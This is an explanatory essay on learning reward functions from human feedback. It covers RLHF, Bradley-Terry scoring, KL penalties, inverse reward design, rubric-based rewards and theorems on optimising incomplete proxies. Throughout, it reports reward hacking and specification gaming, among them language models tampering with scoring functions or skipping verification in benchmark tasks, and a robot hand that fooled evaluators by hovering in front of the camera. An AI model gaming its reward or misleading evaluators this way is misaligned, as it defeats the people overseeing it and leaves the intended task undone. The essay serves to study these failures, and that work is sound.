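# Learning reward functions from repeated human feedback, and whether people can recognise and correct the flaws

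## Why learn a reward function instead of writing one?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which people supply a system's objective by judging what the system does, instead of writing the objective down in advance. It builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. Researchers call the program being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything it has done and observed so far. A robot's actions are motor commands, and a chatbot's are pieces of text.

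The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human evaluators judge samples of the policy's behaviour, a second program called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy trains against those predictions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) says that people define the objective in RLHF and keep refining it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes it before training starts. Much of the method's appeal is that people don't have to get the objective right at the first attempt, so long as they can correct it when the policy does something they did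 not want.

### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect racing. The policy found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timed so that it hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

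The true objective was to finish the race fast. A true objective is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down or measured it. The points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. Scoring well on the reward while failing the true objective is known as reward hacking. The episode contains two separate flaws. The circling was a flaw in behaviour, which anyone watching the screen could see. The flaw in the reward was that the scoring rule gave points for hitting targets and none for finishing. A person could find this second flaw by reading the rules of the game, but a learned reward model has no such rules to read, so evaluators usually have to infer its flaws from what the policy does.

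In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report having collected about 60 cases of this kind. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A reward that works for one system can therefore fail for a stronger one.

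The same problem occurs in recent language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that score the work. DeepSeek-V3 exploited these shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which reports both figures, treats them as suggestive evidence about a single model family. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small text-based worlds in which the model receives one reward while the researchers keep a second, hidden score for safety. In several of these worlds, leading models earned high visible rewards but failed on the hidden score, without any training on the tasks. The failures persisted when the researchers trained smaller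 models there with reinforcement learning.

### Why nobody can list the exceptions

A designer can repair a written reward function by adding a rule for each failure that comes to mind, but the list of possible failures has no obvious end. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the reward covers only the box, the robot has no reason to avoid a vase of water in its path. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. A blanket penalty for changing anything works no better in its simplest form, because it would push the robot to resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway.

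Lawyers and economists know the same difficulty from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not intend delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the agreement states neither exception. People who draft contracts cannot think of every contingency. It takes effort to cover the ones they do think of, and they cannot describe some of them in terms that a court could verify. Reward designers face similar obstacles. They cannot foresee every situation, engineering a reward takes effort, and no known technique can turn some of what they want into a working reward.

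A person hired to carry the boxes under a contract that never mentions vases will still walk round the vase, because law, custom and the fear of a bad reputation supply the missing term. The robot has only its reward, so it has no such reason to avoid the vase. A designer could not fix this by adding "protect the vase" as a general principle, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about a broken vase, but if the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

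Even with more time to draft a reward function, people often do not know what they want from a system until they see what it produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine participants, all experienced in coding, graded a language model's outputs while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not considered, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by rejecting any output in which one of the extracted names was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

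Nine people are a small sample, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern among its participants. It also raises the question of whether people discover what they wanted all along or adjust to the outputs they see. The relaxed rule about proper nouns fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. To the extent that people adjust, judgements collected during training partly reflect the policy that produced the examples, and are a less direct guide to the true objective than they seem.

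Careful drafting by several people brings written criteria closer to what users want, but it can still miss things. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 77 everyday requests, and at least three people agreed on the success criteria for each one. The criteria included things a user would expect without saying so, such as advice on preparing for cold weather when moving from Florida to Minnesota. The drafters still revised their criteria after looking at pilot results, until the criteria accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures.

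A developer can also write principles in prose and leave the details to judgement. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, partly because rules may not cover unforeseen situations. This avoids the brittleness of a formula, but someone must still decide whether a particular behaviour fits the principles, and reward learning collects judgements of this kind.

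### The proposal and its two assumptions

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the fullest early account of the approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They start from the observation that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task. A reward model then learns *what* to achieve from the user's feedback, and a policy learns *how* to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The user only has to judge the result, without knowing which of the many small actions made it good or bad.

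Human feedback can also be used to teach tasks that people cannot demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily perform it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, without a demonstration or a hand-written reward function.

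Leike and colleagues argue that a reward function for acceptable behaviour exists in principle. Let *H* be the set of all histories of actions and observations that count as acceptable behaviour, and suppose that *H* is not empty. Define a reward function that checks the history every few steps and gives a reward if and only if the history is in *H*. Any policy that is optimal for this reward then stays within *H*. They offer this only as an existence proof. It does not show whether a reward model can represent such a function, whether people can teach it with a realistic amount of feedback, or whether training will bring the policy close enough to the optimum.

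Their proposal therefore rests on two explicit assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They note that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. But an image classifier that gets one image in a hundred wrong is usually good enough, whereas even rare errors in a reward model can cause problems. Reinforcement learning steers the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the policy can learn to repeat behaviour that was scored highly by mistake. Leike and colleagues write that a reward model which captures most of an objective, but not all of it, can lead to degenerate solutions, and they call the gaming of reward models "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach.

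The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues compare this to a classic problem in computer science, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick. If everyday tasks are similar, people can train systems to do things that people could not do themselves.

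Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. An evaluator can check a bare "yes" only by working out the answer. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Even where the assumption holds, a task can still be too hard for an unaided person to judge. Leike and colleagues give machine code, large corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem as examples, and propose that evaluators get help from AI assistants that have also learned from human feedback.

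They consider only the case of one system and one user, leaving aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to trade the preferences of different users against each other. They claim that the method is compatible with any ethical outlook, provided that people supply enough feedback. Restricting the scope to one user is a reasonable way to isolate a technical problem. However, developers who train a chatbot for the public collect judgements from many evaluators, and any disagreement among them enters the training data whether or not anyone has planned for it.

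### What repeated correction requires

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. The guess is plausible because the boat is an easy case. Its circling was visible during training, and people agree that the purpose of a race is to finish it.

Evaluators have to keep giving feedback throughout training. In an experiment with Atari games that Leike and colleagues cite, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy against it. The reward model's scores rose while the actual game score plummeted. This is overoptimisation, in which training keeps improving a proxy while the true objective gets worse. The proposed remedy is online feedback, where evaluators judge the current policy's behaviour during training so that they can correct the reward model as the policy finds loopholes in it. This remedy works only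 if five conditions hold.

1. The flaw must occur during training. Evaluators who judge behaviour can react only to what has already happened. If no vase stood in the training room, nobody saw one break. Some outcomes are also too costly to allow even once, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients, and there the warning has to come before the flaw does.

2. An evaluator must notice it. Often evaluators have only partial observation: they see part of what the policy did or caused. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Evaluators may also have everything in view and still lack the time, attention or expertise to spot the mistake, as Casper and colleagues note.

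3. The feedback must point to the right change. Suppose an evaluator compares two clips of the boat and prefers the one without the circling. That preference is consistent with a rule against circles, a rule against lagoons, a rule against catching fire, or a rule in favour of finishing the race. Only the last of these matches the true objective, and a single comparison does not tell them apart.

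4. People must agree on the change. A reward model of the usual kind gives each piece of behaviour one number. If some evaluators want the vase protected at any cost and others want the medical equipment delivered on time, no single number can satisfy both groups.

5. The reward model must generalise the correction. Learned rewards have gaps of their own: Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, observe that they reflect human values only within the finite set of scenarios that designers or annotators provided. Meanwhile the policy keeps changing, and moves into situations that no evaluator has judged. A reward model that has learned to mark down circling in one lagoon may still favour circling round a different cluster of targets, and the evaluators then have a new flaw to find.

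## How do human judgements become a reward function?

Reward learning from comparisons repeats four steps: sample the policy's behaviour, collect comparisons, fit the reward model, and train the policy against it. The experiments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) start this loop from a policy that acts at random.

### The loop in practice

In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, evaluators watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The policy needed far more experience than people could rate, so the only practical way to train it was with a reward model that learned to predict the evaluators' judgements. The evaluators judged less than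 1% of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model scored all of it.

To choose which clips to show evaluators, the researchers trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's application of the method to the language model GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this collects data faster than showing two at a time. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model against the reward model on about 31,000 unlabelled prompts.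 The ranking and training steps could be repeated indefinitely, but most of the comparisons were between answers from models that had only imitated the contractors. A smaller share used answers from models already trained against a reward model, so the feedback was only partly online.

Evaluators compare outputs because scoring them is harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on preference learning for robots, points out that comparisons are also often easier to give than demonstrations, because the evaluator doesn't have to specify precise actions.

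### From comparisons to numbers

An evaluator's answer says which of two outputs is better, but the policy needs a number for each. Researchers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts that evaluators will prefer each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that they will prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. For a video clip, *r* is the sum of the rewards at each moment.

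The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. OpenAI therefore shifted its reward model's scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A high score means that evaluators would probably prefer the output to others, but it may still not be good enough to use.

Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice, averaged over all *N* comparisons:

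loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(preferred output beats rejected output)

A choice to which the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, while one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most.

Suppose that A beats B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and write *d* for the gap r(A) − r(B). The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share of 80%, which happens at

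d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

At this gap the average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores A and B equally. The loss cannot fall to zero because 20 of the answers were for the lower-scoring option.

A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every output. OpenAI built its reward model from the language model itself, replacing the final layer with one that produces a single number. Each comparison adjusts the shared parameters, so a judgement about A and B also changes the scores of outputs that no evaluator has seen. The reward model would be useless for training without this generalisation, but the generalisation can also produce large errors.

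### A wrong score and its correction

If B's score is set at 0, A's is 1.39. A third output, C, which no evaluator has seen, might share some feature with A, such as a confident tone, and the reward model might wrongly extrapolate from A to give C a score of 2. This score implies that C would beat B in 88% of comparisons and A in 65%. Nothing in the data contradicts these predictions. C has the highest score of the three, so training moves the policy towards C.

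The policy now produces C, so evaluators can compare it with B. In 100 comparisons, they prefer B 90 times. The gap that best fits these answers is ln(10/90) = −2.20, which puts C 2.2 below B.

| Output | Score before the new comparisons | Score after them | Predicted wins against B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80%, 80% |
| B | 0 | 0 | – |
| C | 2.00 | −2.20 | 88%, 10% |

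A now has the highest score, and further training moves the policy to A. The reward model also predicts that A would beat C in 97% of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. It calculates this by multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 for A over B by the odds of 9 to 1 for B over C. The prediction is right only if both sets of judgements reflect the same scale of quality.

If the researchers had kept training on the first 100 comparisons, C would have kept its score of 2. More generally, Ziegler and colleagues note that a reward model trained on the original policy's outputs must later score those of a very different policy. In their online runs, they kept collecting judgements of the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the comparisons gathered so far.

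### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Between these updates, the policy can still exploit whatever errors the reward model contains. Developers limit the damage by subtracting a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as. Ziegler and colleagues train on this modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the output. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce an output, the penalty for that output is 2.30 × β. The penalty is usually called the KL penalty because the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability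 distribution differs from another.

Suppose the starting model produces A 30% of the time, B 69% and C 1%, and the reward model still gives C its mistaken score of 2. Without a penalty, the best policy always produces C. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. When β is 1, this gives 61% A, 35% B and 4% C. When β is 0.1, the penalty is too weak to offset the error, and C rises to 94%.

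The starting model therefore acts as a prior belief, which the reward updates. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops this interpretation and argues that it explains why the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the starting model to keep text coherent and on topic in one task where evaluators judged only the style of a passage, such as whether it was positive in tone. When they let the policy move further from that model, the reward rose but the text became less natural.

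The penalty was still standard when the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presented the same objective. But with β at 1, the penalty keeps the policy in the example producing B about a third of the time, although evaluators clearly prefer A. It would also discourage C just as strongly if C were excellent. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) tested a version that weights the penalty by how certain the starting model was of its own predictions. This worked better than the uniform penalty on addition problems.

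So the KL penalty can slow the policy's move towards C, but it doesn't measure whether C is any good, and someone still has to look at C to judge that.

### What the formula assumes about evaluators

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that evaluators' errors are random, and that evaluators judge clear differences more reliably than small ones. As the gap between two outputs grows, the predicted error rate falls from 50% towards zero.

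Small differences may be hard to judge. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four outputs, which were often similar, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of their comparisons.

The assumption about clear differences is less plausible. Christiano and colleagues note that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, however large the difference is, and they therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. An evaluator can press the wrong key or look away, for example. Under this assumption no output can be expected to win more than 95% of its comparisons, and the same data produce different rewards. A's 80 wins in 100 now put it ln 5 = 1.61 above B instead of 1.39, and C's 90 losses put it 2.83 below B instead of 2.20.

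The gap between two rewards thus depends on how often evaluators disagree or err, rather than on how much they care about the difference. If they prefer A to B 100 times out of 100, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters, a common way to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, which also discourages extreme scores. Even so, a trivial improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that evaluators often overlook.

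More comparisons average out random errors, but they don't correct systematic ones. Suppose most evaluators prefer A because it sounds confident, although it contains a factual mistake. With another thousand comparisons, the reward model would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, warns that a model can infer preferences poorly if it leaves out biases. The 80 wins might also come from 80 people who always prefer A and 20 who always prefer B, in which case nobody has made an error. The formula gives a gap of 1.39 in all these cases.

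### Other kinds of feedback

People can correct a system in many ways besides comparing its outputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that most of them fit a single formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it leads to:

P(choice) ∝ exp(k × reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for)

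The number *k* sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and *k* equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Feedback | What the person chose | What they could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One of two outputs | The other output |
| Demonstration | The behaviour they showed | Any other behaviour they could have shown |
| Physical correction | A push on the robot | Any other push |
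| Verbal feedback | A sentence, standing for the behaviours that fit it | Any other sentence |
| Switching the robot off | The robot stops where it is | The robot carries on |
| Written reward function | A formula, standing for the behaviour it produces | Any other formula |

The system rarely observes what the last column lists, so it has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function.

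How much a piece of feedback reveals depends on those alternatives. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If an evaluator compares two paths that both reach the goal, and only one crosses the rug, the answer carries information about the rug but not the goal. A demonstration carries information about both, because the person could also have shown a path that missed the goal. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers generally cannot recover a unique reward from demonstrations, that a system that learns from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

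Physical corrections are quick but hard to interpret. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns the arm to its old path as soon as the person lets go. The researchers instead treat the push as evidence about the objective, so the robot stays lower for the rest of the task. But nobody can push a jointed arm precisely. The same push may tilt the mug, and the robot could learn that the person wanted it tilted. To reduce such unintended learning, the researchers had the robot update only the one feature most closely related to the push.

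The ambiguity gets worse when several objects are nearby. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table and lengthens its path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person move the laptop instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. Because only the laptop's position changes, the correction must be about the laptop. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of the four models learned from corrections to the robot's motion that the laptop was the thing to avoid. With edits to the scene, one model learned something close to the right rule, two marked too wide an area, and one failed. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show how well other people would use the method.

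Verbal feedback can name the laptop directly, but the system still has to translate the words into behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction such as "Do not go over the water" as standing for all the paths that comply with it, each equally likely. This doesn't settle whether the speaker would still want to avoid the water if the only dry path were very long.

### A written reward as evidence

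The last row of the table covers the hand-written reward functions that reward learning is supposed to replace. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a system should treat such a function as evidence about what its designer wanted, rather than take it literally.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. The robot later encounters lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava because the designer never thought of it, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into it.

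Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments they had in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(k × true value of the behaviour it produces in those environments)

The robot uses this to infer which objectives the designer might have had. The original environment had no lava, so an objective that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The written reward fits both objectives equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about lava even though that reward gives it a definite value. The robot then plans for the worst case among the objectives that remain plausible, and drives round the lava.

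Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. With this method, the robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. All the methods did worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier. The robot that followed the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes mislabelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the classifier had already sorted the terrain into types, which made it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain. The researchers also built a case of reward hacking, in which two sensors gave matching readings for the target during design but conflicting readings later. The robot went to the target that both sensors detected.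 They compare this to the boat race, where scoring points may go along with winning when the designer chooses the reward but not afterwards.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss unexpected benefits, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. Their version assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features and that designers' errors are independent of one another. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the first assumption and requires only that the robot can compute which objectives remain probable.

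The same reasoning, applied to the three outputs, would have given C a wide range of possible scores instead of a single score of 2. A cautious policy would have stayed with A until an evaluator had judged C.

### Rubrics, AI graders and automatic tests

In 2025 and 2026, much of the reward used to train language models has come from sources other than a reward model fitted to human comparisons. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual move from human judgements of individual outputs to reusable evaluators, and then to rewards that need no human evaluation of new outputs.

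Automatic tests are the simplest case. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run generated code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People may still have written the solutions and tests, and Yang and colleagues count a person's answer to each task as human supervision even when a computer does the marking. If the tests miss a bug, the reward will not penalise any program for it.

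Developers increasingly use rubrics for the many tasks that have no single correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria for assessing a model's outputs. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. A second language model, the AI grader, usually answers the questions, and a formula combines its answers into one number.

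*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts, for which experts had curated an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each. A Gemini model graded the outputs of a much smaller Qwen model against these criteria, and the grades served as the reward. Grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The experts had finished their work before training began, and no person had to judge the new outputs to produce the reward.

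Models can write the criteria as well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model a question and a reference answer, and has it list what a good response needs. The model labels each item as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall, and gives it a weight. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution, a written statement of general principles such as Anthropic's, as a general source of criteria, and a rubric of this kind as its version for one prompt.

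Someone must also decide how to combine the verdicts. Adding up the points for each satisfied criterion is common, but it can count the same thing twice when criteria overlap. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam scoring that treats the whole pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality. Across four sets of tasks, this method scored 1.7 points higher than the paper's standard training method.

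The AI grader can also make mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the grader's quality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models scored each example response, and researchers trained the grader to reproduce their median score on each criterion before using it. The median reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it would preserve any mistake that most of the models share.

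Human judgement often enters these systems when someone writes or checks the materials behind the reward. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) reports that existing methods typically rely on expert answers, large sets of human preferences or extensive annotation to build good rubrics. It proposes having a model take on several roles to generate the criteria without reference answers. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by having the policy write the rubrics for its own training, and write new ones as it improves.

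A rubric remains a proxy, however carefully people write it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's responses overall. The disagreement persisted with a stronger grader, which suggests that the rubric left something out.

In the original loop, evaluators would have compared the trained model's new outputs directly and might have noticed this. When the reward comes from a fixed rubric, somebody has to inspect those outputs separately and then revise the criteria. Yang and colleagues describe systems that automate the revision too, including one that rewrites its rubrics during training from stored analyses of the policy's behaviour. Such a system keeps revising the reward, but the new evidence about flaws comes from a model's analysis, and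 a person sees it only if the developer arranges for someone to check.

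## In theory, when can repeated correction replace a complete specification?

People could make up for an incomplete reward by stepping in before its omissions do much damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that a system left alone with an incomplete proxy reward can eventually make things arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, under strong assumptions about both the person and the system, a person who keeps replacing the proxy can keep making things better.

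### A world with limited resources

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person values. The person's utility, the true objective, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so some combinations of attributes are impossible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a system that increases a proxy, which can include only J attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system keeps increasing the proxy until it is as high as the resources allow.

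Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and their utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

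Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. The squares already add up to 100, so an increase in A or B has to come at the expense of C or D. If the system keeps A equal to B and C equal to D, it passes through these states:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Utility | Utility if C and D were still 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
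| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 28 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 28.1 |

At first the trade is good, because a small increase in A reduces C by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the two amounts are equal, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) a further small increase in A reduces C by seven times as much. Raising the proxy by its last 0.14 points lowers utility by almost 1.9.

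A person who sees all four attributes can stop the system or rewrite the proxy when utility is 20, the highest the resources allow. An evaluator with partial observation, who sees only A and B and believes that C and D are still 7 each, thinks utility is climbing to 28.1 and never has a reason to intervene.

### How far utility can fall

C and D end at zero because the system can lower any omitted attribute that is above its floor and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its floor (Theorem 1).

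Theorem 2 gives a condition under which, for any utility level *u*, however low, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility down to *u* or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every *u*, the states that are within the resource limit and at least as good as *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than *u*. The condition tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes steadily harder to raise. It fails if, for example, one unit of an attribute can always be traded for one unit of another that is worth twice as much, because the trade then always increases utility.

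In the recommender example, the fall in utility is limited because the floors are at 0. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows the role of the floor more clearly with a smaller example. Utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. With floors of 0, the system ends at about (4.25, 0), which is a loss if the world started at (3, 3) but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2). If y could fall to −100, x would still reach only 4.32, and utility would end at about −95.7.

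Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail under such functions too. Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If both hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than it started.

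The recommender example doesn't meet this condition. With C at 0 and the other three attributes at 5.77, utility would be 17.3, which is above the starting value of 16. The site still ends up worse off because the system drives both C and D to 0, which limits utility to 14.1. So Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Neither condition determines how soon the decline begins, which depends on the path the system takes.

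### Replacing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person sees the state of the world and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Without further assumptions, this isn't enough. The system might raise A from 1 to 1.01 and let D drop from 7 to 0 for no reason. The proxy would go up from 2 to 2.01 while utility fell from 16 to about 9. Since a system could do this as soon as it starts, the person can't guarantee any gain, and can only be sure of avoiding a loss by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

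Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it never changes the attributes more than it needs to for a given gain in the proxy. An efficient system may still reduce diversity or well-being, but only to increase revenue or engagement.

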